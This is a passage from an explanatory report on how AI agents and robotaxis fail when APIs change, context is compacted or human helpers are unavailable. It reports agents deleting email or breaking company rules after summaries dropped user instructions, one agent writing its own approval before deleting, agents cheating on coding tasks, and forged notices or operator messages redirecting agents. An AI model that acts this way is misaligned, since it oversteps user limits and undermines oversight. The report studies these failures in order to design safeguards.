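| Deprecation header | The date from which the provider discourages use | Store the date and alert the maintainers; calls still work |
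| Sunset header | The date after which the service will probably stop | Plan a replacement, and stop retrying if calls fail after that date |
| Tool-list notice in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | The available tools have changed | Fetch the list again and compare it with the tested copy |

Version numbers let a provider change its interface without immediately breaking existing clients. Developers who used the Assistants API specified version 1 or 2 in each request. OpenAI announced in April 2024 that version 1 would close by the end of the year, and set the date at December 18. Moving to version 2 gave developers 20 more months. Specifying a version therefore postpones a change, and developers have to use that time to prepare.

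A header is a line of information sent with a web reply but separate from its content. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a header that gives the date, past or future, on which a service is deprecated. The service behaves as before, but after that date developers must no longer assume that it will stay the same. In the paper's example, a service is deprecated on June 30, 2023, and has a Sunset date one year later. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) treats the Sunset date as a hint, since the provider may change or cancel it. After that date, a caller may get an error, a redirection to another address, or no reply.

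Both headers can include a link to migration instructions, and Wilde warns developers to verify these before acting on them. This matters more for an agent than for ordinary code, because a language model can read and follow the instructions. If a forged notice says that payments have moved to a new address, an agent that follows it would send the shop's payment requests there. The software should pass the notice to a person and leave the address unchanged.

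These signals often don't arrive. API Evangelist, a website that catalogues API descriptions, found only six providers in its catalogue that declare the Sunset header, although others may send it without documenting it. The header reaches only the code that makes the web request, and the language model receives only the text that code passes on, which may not include headers. If another company runs the connector between the assistant and the payment provider, that company receives the warning.

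In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's software (the client) fetches a list of the tools on a server, and the server can announce that the list has changed. Since the release of July 28, 2026, the client has had to subscribe to these notices (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification, servers must not send kinds of notice that the client has not requested, so an agent whose developer forgot to subscribe gets none. Support has been patchy in both clients and servers. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complain that Cursor ignores the notice during a session. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* records that GitLab's own server still had to add support for it.

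Tool lists now also carry a freshness time, which limits how long software should reuse a stored copy. If that time is one hour and the shop handles ten refunds a minute, the assistant could process 600 refunds with an outdated list. Even an immediate notice covers only changes to what is in the list, such as a tool's name, description and expected fields. If a provider starts counting in cents without editing any of these, the change triggers no notice.

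The Model Context Protocol is itself an interface that changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it previously had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. The July release set a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, but it also removed the opening exchange that software and servers used to start a session. The request that fetches the tool list kept its name, but according to the protocol's changelog, the reply no longer varies between connections. Software that relied on a separate list for each session would have to change.

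### Putting a known change into the envelope

An announced API retirement gives a shop time to prepare, much as a snow forecast lets the operator of an automated vehicle that cannot handle snow cancel trips in advance. In Shakeri's form, the shop could add the statement `date < August 26, 2026` to the assistant's envelope. When the statement becomes false, the assistant leaves its envelope on a date the shop has known for a year, and the shop has already decided what happens next. A sudden outage comes without warning, so the degraded mode has to be ready at all times.

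OpenWidget, whose website assistant ran on OpenAI's API, prepared in this way. In *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), the company told customers it would switch the assistant off on August 25, one day before the deadline, and that the rest of the product would keep working. Customers still lost access to their assistant's chat history, but the company chose the shutdown date and explained the loss beforehand, while the forum developer's help bot simply stopped.

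The comparison with weather fails after an API's retirement date, because snow melts and the vehicle can resume its trips, but a withdrawn API doesn't return. If a circuit breaker made a trial call every minute, every call would fail. A degraded mode that starts on a retirement date therefore needs a named person responsible for ending it, by connecting a replacement or removing the function permanently.

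Rehearsing the shutdown can reveal dependencies that nobody has recorded. One developer in OpenAI's forum thread argued that the company should have blocked the API a week early while keeping the data, so that users would complain in time. The shop can run its own rehearsal by disabling the old tool for an hour, a month before the deadline, and seeing what stops working.

Unannounced changes of unit need a different precaution. The shop can keep one old order with a known price, such as a kettle at 49 euros, and have its software look up that order every few minutes. If the lookup returns 4,900, the software suspends refunds before the assistant misreads many more orders. Programmers call such checks contract tests. The test would also catch a renamed field that the service silently ignores, if the software uses that field in its request. For payments, the shop could send one euro to its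 own account and compare the bank statement with the request.

When someone updates the assistant, the checks around it have to change too. If the provider adds a legitimate order status, such as "partly refunded", rules learned from past results, like Panthi and Abdelfattah's, would flag every order with that status, and the assistant would enter degraded mode even though the data was correct.

The shop also has to decide whether the assistant may adapt by itself in the meantime. For an order lookup, the risk is small if the service rejects unknown fields, because a wrong guess at the new name only produces another error, but a wrong guess about a payment field can move money. The software could therefore store the schema the shop tested and compare it with the current one before each payment. If they differ, the assistant keeps looking up orders and recording claims but makes no payments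 until a person approves the new schema.

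## Context that is cut short

The shop can notice a changed schema because its software keeps a tested copy outside the agent. Instructions often exist only in the text the model works from, and software has to shorten that text once it outgrows the context window. An instruction lost this way no longer limits what the agent does.

### How the text gets shortened

A context window holds from about 128,000 tokens in some models to 1 million in others. When little room is left, the software around the model has three common options:

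- It drops the oldest messages, which often include the user's opening instructions.
- It clips tool results, either by cutting a long one short or by clearing old ones. Some software leaves a note in place of a cleared result, so the agent can see the gap and call the tool again. Without a note, clipping is a quiet failure. If a lookup returns 60 orders and the software passes on 40, the refund assistant may tell a customer that an order does not exist.
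- It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize the session, then deletes the earlier text and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction.

Most coding agents compact when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks an agent to go through 1,400 old emails in the claims mailbox, and the software compacts the session after 900.

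| Part of the context | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Go through the mailbox and suggest what we can delete" | "Goal: clear old mail from the claims mailbox" |
| Limit | "Do not delete anything until I confirm" | Missing |
| Work so far | Full text of 900 emails | "Checked 900 of 1,400; 620 are newsletters or expired offers" |
| Newest message | "Keep going" | "Keep going" |

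Before compaction, "keep going" means that the agent should read the next email. Afterwards, the agent could reasonably take it to mean deleting the 620 emails, because the summary contains what the agent needs to continue but omits the condition under which it was allowed to.

Summaries are short even when the session was long. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that summarizing sessions of 100,000 tokens shrank them by a factor of 182 on average, and that summaries of 10,000-token sessions were about the same length. The summary of a long session therefore has to leave out a larger share of the text, which can include the user's rules. In one set of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90% of the users' rules at 10,000 tokens and a far smaller share at 100,000.

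### The deleted emails of a Meta researcher

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, reported such a case with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer in her home and had access to her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent, she wrote, "lost my original instruction" and began deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

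Her screenshots support part of this. As Willison describes them, they show the agent running commands to trash old mail while she sends four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". They do not show the summary, so they cannot establish that compaction removed the instruction. Compaction also would not explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were presumably newer than the summary. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If so, her longer messages may not have triggered it.

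The agent's own explanation adds little. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Taken literally, this contradicts her account, but her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer without the original in its context.

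Other causes are possible. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but that she might have missed one.

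The incident lacks independent confirmation. TechCrunch could not verify what happened to the inbox, and *Incident 1542* (2026) in the AI Incident Database rests on a single press report and says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Later accounts went further than the evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes a trade fair speaker who said the agent "deleted her entire inbox", whereas the agent itself reported trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. The screenshots are good evidence of the deletions, but the explanation of their cause, though plausible, comes from the person affected.

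### Experiments that remove the instruction

Wang and colleagues recreated the case with an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the experiment on lasting tool faults. It had to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to, and the software compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to that point, then continued each one five times with messages such as "Keep going" that never authorized a deletion.

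The agent deleted no email before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 continuations, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent deleted email in 37% of the continuations without the instruction and in 8% of those with it. Each session's five continuations shared one summary, so these rates rest on only 20 summaries, but the gap is large and fits Yue's explanation.

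Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar gap with seven other models. Each agent received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, did some unrelated work and then received a request that would break the rule. No agent broke the rule with the full text in view, but after compaction the agents broke it in 30% of trials. In a check of 81 compacted trials, the agents never broke the rule in the 18 where it survived compaction, but they broke it in 40% of the other 63.

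How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents built on any of three models broke the rules in 7 to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, but GLM-5.1 itself broke them in 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek. After compaction, violations of ordinary company rules rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not destroying a live database, rose by only 6, because the models often refuse requests that break those rules without being told to. The rules most at risk are therefore the ones that only the user or the company knows. Chen made the summaries deliberately short, which raises all these rates.

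Newer software still loses instructions when it summarizes an agent's context. Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule is not restored. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents' scores hardly fell, since they could reread their own files to see what they had built. A company that judges its agent by completed tasks would probably not notice the loss. However, some agents had begun to cheat before the first summary, so lost rules do not explain why they started.

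Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of users' instructions. The summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

### Why this differs from a lost sensor

When a vehicle loses a camera, its operational design domain (ODD) is still in memory, and Colwell's vehicle only adds restrictions to it. Cutting an AI agent's context short can remove the restrictions the agent was working under.

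If the refund assistant's envelope is written as a list of statements, as in Shakeri, and the list loses the one about the 200-euro limit and the supervisor's approval, an unapproved 350-euro refund satisfies all the others. Removing a statement never makes the envelope smaller and usually makes it larger, so the agent is allowed to do more, as at PocketOS.

The agent also cannot tell when a summary has left out a rule, because nothing in the summary indicates how many rules it should contain. A vehicle, by contrast, can tell when a camera stops sending images. One of the methods that Salle and colleagues tested saves the complete session to a file and mentions the file in the summary, but an agent that does not know a rule is missing has little reason to look there.

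The software around the agent is in a better position because it carries out the compaction and can detect when it happens. It could also check each summary against a stored list of rules. That check is difficult if another model has to judge whether a paraphrase still contains the rule. The judges Chen used agreed with one another in only 62 to 83% of cases.

### Finding exhausted context in an agent's logs

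A company might try to detect such faults from telemetry, the automatic record of an agent's calls, their timing and their results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* with a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. They ran five applications, each with several cooperating agents, introduced one of ten faults and asked language models to name the fault from the record, allowing three ranked guesses.

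One of the ten faults is "context overflow", in which the test software adds an oversized response to the model's context. To confirm that the fault had a detectable effect, the researchers checked that the output was more than 1.3 times as large as in a run without the fault. Each fault occurred in 25 runs.

| Model reading the record | Context overflow among its three candidates | Tool failure among its three candidates |
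|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

With eleven possible answers, including "no fault", three random guesses would include the right one in about 7 of 25 runs. Four of the five models did worse than that, and the smallest reached 8 of 25 only because it also named context overflow in many runs that had a different fault. A tool failure leaves an explicit error in the record, but an oversized response looks normal unless the reader knows the usual size. When the models also received the record of a fault-free run on the same input, Qwen3-14B's rate for context overflow rose by 55 percentage points. A shop has no fault-free copy of a live conversation, but it could record the typical size of each tool's replies.

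The benchmark covers the event that fills the context but does not test for lost instructions, and a summary that omits a rule may be no larger or slower than one that includes it. The benchmark's low scores therefore don't directly measure how often a monitor would catch a case like Yue's, but they give little reason to rely on a monitor.

### Limits enforced outside the context

The deletion tool in the inbox experiment had no approval check, so only the text in the context could keep the agent from deleting emails. If the tool had refused every call until the software recorded the user's consent, the 30 continuations with deletions would have ended in blocked calls, whatever the summary contained. The consent has to come through a channel the agent cannot write to, such as a button. In one continuation, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email.

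The limit also has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent trashed mail with typed commands, so a check on a single delete function might not have stopped it. A mailbox credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have stopped it, just as a narrower token would have protected the database at PocketOS.

This remedy suits rules about actions and access. It cannot enforce a rule such as "always search the web before answering", which Wang and colleagues class as a process rule, the type that summaries kept least often. Someone must also set the limit beforehand, because a condition that a user types mid-session does not change permissions by itself. The safest default is to lock every irreversible function from the start and unlock it on request.

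### Instructions reloaded after each summary

Software can instead store the rules separately and insert them word for word after every compaction. Chen found that this cut violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test, the agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, so repeating the rules did not make them overcautious.

Some software already does this for part of the text. Many frameworks don't summarize the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in that message, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user had typed the rule. Keeping the first message of a session also protects whatever it contains, but Yue gave her instruction partway through, after she had set the agent to work on other accounts.

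To catch such later rules, Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting rule to a list, which the software appended to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules, compared with 1 to 12% in ordinary summaries. Its lowest rate was 88%, for rules about actions, which matter most when the agent can delete things.

The model may still disobey a rule after it is reloaded. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations instead of 30. In one of them it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Chen's result of zero violations comes from trials in which the agent had to make a single decision, while the inbox agent worked for many steps from a summary that might already have turned "suggest" into "delete". Reloading also cannot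 remove the risk from forged messages, because the model cannot reliably tell a real rule change from a false one if both arrive as text. In Chen's tests, a forged message that claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the rule raised violations from zero to 17%, and a label stating that no message could cancel the rule only reduced this to 10%.

### A halt until the user restates the task

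The third remedy is a degraded mode that starts with every compaction. The software blocks irreversible actions, but the agent can still read, sort and draft. The user has to restate the task before the agent can delete anything. The software doesn't have to detect that a rule was lost, because it assumes every summary may be incomplete.

The delay from halting depends on how often the software compacts. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, while no model averaged more than about two compactions with a limit of 380,000. If the agent needed a deletion after each compaction and the user took ten minutes to respond, 28 halts would add more than four and a half hours. An agent that collects its deletions and asks about them together at the end would halt only once, though the user may not be there to answer.

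Restating the task also puts the rule back in the context only as text, and the 13 continuations with deletions show that this is not enough. The restatement should therefore unlock only a specific action, such as deleting the 620 listed emails.

The refund assistant would rarely need such a halt. The shop can put the 200-euro limit in the code that makes payments, where no summary can remove it. It can also save a customer's request for store credit instead of cash in a field of the claim record, which the software rereads before it pays.

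## The San Francisco blackout and Waymo's overloaded human helpers

Halting until a person answers works only if someone is free to answer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a large fleet of driverless taxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, to send requests for help to the same small group of remote staff.

### What happened on December 20, 2025

The first power cut began at about 9:40 a.m., and by 3 p.m. about 30% of the city had no power, CBS News reported. The main cause was a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company. More than 130,000 customers lost power, and many traffic lights went out.

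Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn. Sometimes the software first asks Remote Assistance, a team of people at distant call centers, to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff give advice that the car's software can reject, and they do not drive the car.

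The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, and from the city's answer to it, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Others come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which includes the mayor's text messages.

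| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
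| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of Waymo cars causing problems |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts of the blackout, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026), mistakenly report the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96% of the stops, the car started driving again by itself. The total also includes ordinary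 delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a smaller figure, 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections and waiting for instructions. This is probably the number of cars that people had to retrieve. The county's transportation authority counts at least 63 manual retrievals (SFCTA, 2026), and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved a car in two cases. Some of the cars Waymo retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic. The number of cars that blocked an intersection for several minutes before driving on is unknown.

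SFMTA found 42 separate reports of problems with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

### Too many requests or no mobile service

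Waymo attributes its staff's late answers to the number of requests. The other explanation is that the power cut disabled the mobile network, so the cars could not reach the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News said the cars lost communication with their base when 5G service failed.

The best evidence for lost mobile service comes from a Waymo spokesperson, who wrote that the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*). Waymo didn't mention connectivity in its filing five weeks later, although the CPUC had asked directly what caused the stops. Perhaps its engineers had found by then that reception mattered little.

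The evidence for a queue is stronger than the evidence for a network failure. Waymo saw a surge in requests, so many of the cars must have had a working connection. The cars also drove among dark signals for about five hours before delays became widespread. A network failure could fit that timing too, if batteries at the cell sites ran down during the afternoon, but none of the accounts includes records from the mobile networks. Overload was probably the main cause, and it is unknown how much poor reception contributed. Neither explains the earliest problems, since a Waymo car was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge.

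Waymo could settle most of this by publishing when each request from a car was sent, when it arrived and when someone answered it. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, its representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

It is also unclear why the requests rose so late. In KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* (2026), Brad Templeton, who used to work at Waymo, suggested that human drivers gradually stopped following the four-way-stop rule and the cars' software could no longer predict confidently what they would do. He inferred this from outside the company. If he is right, the requests depended on other drivers' behavior as well as on the number of dark signals, and cars stuck in traffic could have generated further requests.

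### How a queue of requests builds up

A short calculation shows how quickly helpers can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars share 70 helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for its whole fleet of 3,000 cars. It has not published how often its cars ask for help, so the request rates here are invented.

Let N be the number of cars, c the number of helpers, s the minutes a helper spends on each request and Z the minutes a car drives between an answer and its next request. R is the response time, from sending a request to receiving the answer. Each car sends one request every Z + R minutes, so the fleet sends N/(Z + R) per minute. The helpers can answer at most c/s per minute. Once they are all busy, the two rates are equal:

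N/(Z + R) = c/s, and therefore R = N·s/c − Z

If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 38 of the 70 helpers are busy and a car gets its answer in a minute. If each car drives for only 5 minutes, it gets its answer in about 6.4 minutes (800/70 − 5).

| Driving time between requests (invented) | Helpers busy | Response time | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 38 | 1 minute | 38 |
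| 10 minutes | 70 | 1.4 minutes | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 70 | 6.4 minutes | 450 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 9.4 minutes | 660 |

The helpers reach their limit when the cars drive for about 10.4 minutes between requests. Each minute of driving below that adds a minute to the response time. At 9.4 minutes the response time is two minutes, the point at which the CPUC may count a stop. A manager watching response times would therefore see almost no change until the system was close to overload. The formula leaves out random bunching of requests, which would make waits near the limit somewhat longer.

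The example also leaves out Waymo's other cities. If the remaining 2,200 cars joined the same queue and each drove for an hour between requests, the response time would rise from 6.4 to about 15 minutes for every car, in Phoenix as well as San Francisco.

Waymo's own figures suggest that its cars sent fewer requests than in the 5-minute row. Seventy helpers, each answering one request a minute, could handle 4,200 an hour, but the cars crossed only somewhat more than 7,000 dark signals all day. If those crossings were spread evenly between noon and 6 p.m., there were about 20 a minute, and 20 helpers could have kept up even if every crossing needed a one-minute confirmation. Something else must have contributed to the overload, such as a sharp peak, several requests per crossing, requests about other problems, slower answers or fewer than 70 people on duty. Waymo has also told the Senate that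 these exchanges "typically last only seconds", according to The Verge, which makes the backlog harder to explain by the number of requests alone. If each exchange took ten seconds, 800 cars would each have to send a request about every two minutes to keep 70 helpers busy. A poor mobile connection could have slowed each exchange, so the two explanations may partly overlap.

### One cause that affects every car

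On an ordinary day, the cars' requests are mostly unrelated. One car meets a badly parked truck, and another can't interpret a cyclist's hand signal. In the 20-minute example, an average of 38 cars need help at once, and the number would seldom exceed 50 by chance. A planner who looked only at such days would think 70 helpers were more than enough.

The blackout made hundreds of cars request help more often during the same hours. Engineers call this a correlated or common-cause failure, in which parts that seem to fail independently fail together because they depend on the same thing. Waymo's remote staff were a good fallback for a single car, but every car relied on the same people, so they were a poor fallback when the whole fleet needed help at once.

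The blackout also affected the measures meant to deal with stopped cars. Waymo's facilities lost power too. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline, so the overload that had left cars blocking streets also delayed the people trying to report them. Firefighters and other first responders then had to move some cars themselves.

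Stopping in place becomes less safe as more cars do it. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher interviewed by Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, pointed out that drivers go around a single stalled taxi but not a row of them. On KQED, Jeffrey Tumlin, a former director of SFMTA, said the city had asked driverless-car companies for six years what their cars would do if an earthquake cut both power and mobile service. He said the answer was that they would stop wherever they were and wait for rescue. He thinks this follows from defining safety as avoiding collisions, since a stationary car rarely hits anything. A minimal risk condition therefore has to be judged by how many vehicles may need it at once and where.

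The refund assistant's fail-safe response has the same weakness, because one outage at the payment provider sends every open conversation to the same few employees. A company can estimate the effect beforehand by calculating how long its staff would need to handle one simultaneous request from every system. With 3,000 cars, 70 helpers and one minute per request, they would need about 43 minutes.

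### Waymo's changes and the reaction of critics and regulators

Waymo told the CPUC about two changes that address the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there send fewer requests about dark signals and one decision by a person replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. This resembles a circuit breaker that counts failures across all of a shop's conversations.

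The first change removes some human checks when intersections are most chaotic. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution during early deployment and is adapting them to its current scale. The 7,000 crossings give some support for relaxing the checks, but they don't show how safely the cars cross without a confirmation, because Waymo has not said how many crossings involved one.

Adding staff is another remedy. In the 5-minute example, 133 helpers could answer every request in one minute, nearly twice as many as the assumed 70. At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. Waymo could also take cars off the road earlier, since 70 helpers can promptly serve only 420 cars at that request rate. Removing cars takes time because Waymo's protocol is to finish the trips in progress, according to a company manager in an account by The Voice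 of San Francisco.

Two academics who study driverless vehicles called for regulation. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told reporters that regulators should now require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to the Cyprus Mail. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. The queue for helpers is a reason to require such permits, because response time depends on the ratio of cars to helpers. A company that adds cars faster than helpers moves closer to overloading them, even if its software stays the same.

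William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the cars' dependence on people. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and that regulators had created the weakness by requiring a 5G connection. The 5G requirement does not explain why cars waited at dark signals, since Waymo describes the confirmation checks as its own. Riggs's point about pulling over is stronger, because a car that can leave the intersection and park by itself after, say, a minute without an answer does not need a helper to be safe, however long the queue is. Cummings's backup staff would help with an overload, but not if the cars could not reach them.

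At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later in its filing. SFMTA then asked the CPUC to work with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, on requiring emergency plans that grow with fleet size. SFMTA also wanted companies to test the plans in exercises with the city.

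A California law passed in 2024 required companies, by July 1, 2026, to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The limit would have applied to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars. U.S. Senator Ed Markey investigated the remote staff of seven companies, and Senator Markey's office (2026) announced a bill on where such staff may work, their qualifications and how long signals may take to reach them. The published outline does not mention a minimum number of helpers per car.

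### The floods of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars became stuck, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described two that blocked traffic. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and already reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m. One passenger said her car sat in a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote staff got it into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

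No reports of that day mention a backlog of requests, and five stuck cars are far fewer than 1,593 stops. The remedy for the blackout would not have helped, because a person can confirm that a car may cross a dark intersection but can't make a flooded street passable. More decisive driving is dangerous in water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and that another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a software update. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) infers that Waymo now prefers its cars to stop when in doubt, even if they block traffic.

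Before the next storm, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In the blackout it had suspended service about an hour after requests surged, and in the first storm only when cars were already stuck. Cars kept in their depots don't need remote help, but the city loses the service, in this case during Thanksgiving week. A company has days to decide when a storm is forecast, but may have only minutes after a substation fire. In the first hour of a sudden outage, cars still need a way to clear an intersection when no remote helper answers.

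## Agents whose human approver does not answer

Waymo's cars had too few people to ask, and a software agent working at night may have nobody. Suppose the shop's developer leaves a coding agent running on the order system. At 3 a.m. it reaches a migration, a change to the structure of the live database, that needs the developer's consent, but the developer won't be back until 9.

Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128 hours, or 76% of the time. An approver's absence is therefore an ordinary operating condition, more like nightfall than a dead camera. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle whose operating domain is limited to daylight. The shop can likewise include the developer's working hours in the agent's operating limits and decide beforehand what the agent does outside them.

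### Five responses at 3 a.m.

The agent could wait, refuse the change and do other work, ask a second person, proceed without consent, or undo what it has done and stop. The consequences of each choice depend on the migration. Suppose one migration moves old records to a larger disk, and without it the database will run out of space at 5 a.m. and the shop will stop taking orders. Another deletes a column of old delivery notes that nobody has backed up, and could just as well run next week.

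| Response | Urgent: disk full at 5 a.m. | Irreversible: deleting the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The shop loses four hours of orders, and the agent does nothing else | The night's other work stays undone |
| Refuse and do other work | The shop loses the same orders, but other tasks get done | Only tasks that need the deletion are delayed |
| Ask a second person | Someone loses sleep, and the shop probably stays open | The colleague may not know who uses the notes |
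| Proceed | The shop stays open if the change is right | A mistake is permanent |
| Undo and stop | The database is consistent, but the disk still fills up | Possible only before the deletion |

Waiting does more harm if the agent has already started. A half-finished database migration can lock the tables it is changing, which can hold up customers' orders until the developer replies. The agent should ask before it begins, or undo its partial work before it waits. Databases support undoing work with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or are all cancelled, but cancelling a transaction does not recall an email the agent has already sent.

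A rough calculation shows when waiting is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the change is wrong, d the probability that the approver would catch the mistake, L the loss if nobody does, c the cost of each hour of delay and T the number of hours. Waiting pays if

p·d·L > c·T

Suppose the chance that a change is wrong (p) is 5%, the chance that the approver would catch the error (d) is 80%, and a closed shop loses 500 euros an hour. A four-hour wait then costs 2,000 euros. If a wrong change takes 1,000 euros of work to repair, the approver's check is worth 40 euros, and the agent should proceed. If a wrong change destroys records worth 100,000 euros, the check is worth 4,000 euros, and the agent should wait. When the change is not urgent, the cost of waiting (c) is close to zero, and the agent should nearly always wait. These numbers are guesses, and an agent in the middle of a task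 is unlikely to guess them well, so the shop has to decide which migrations may proceed without approval before staff leave for the day.

### What current products do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a non-interactive mode for scheduled jobs. Anthropic says these runs now start in Manual mode, where the software denies any tool call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it beforehand, for example with a rule. Some companies connect a program that passes permission requests to a person, and the run then waits for the program's answer unless the developer starts it with `--permission-prompts none`. According to Anthropic, that setting makes the software deny the request, send the model a message that nobody can approve it and not to retry, and continue the run. The final result lists the denials.

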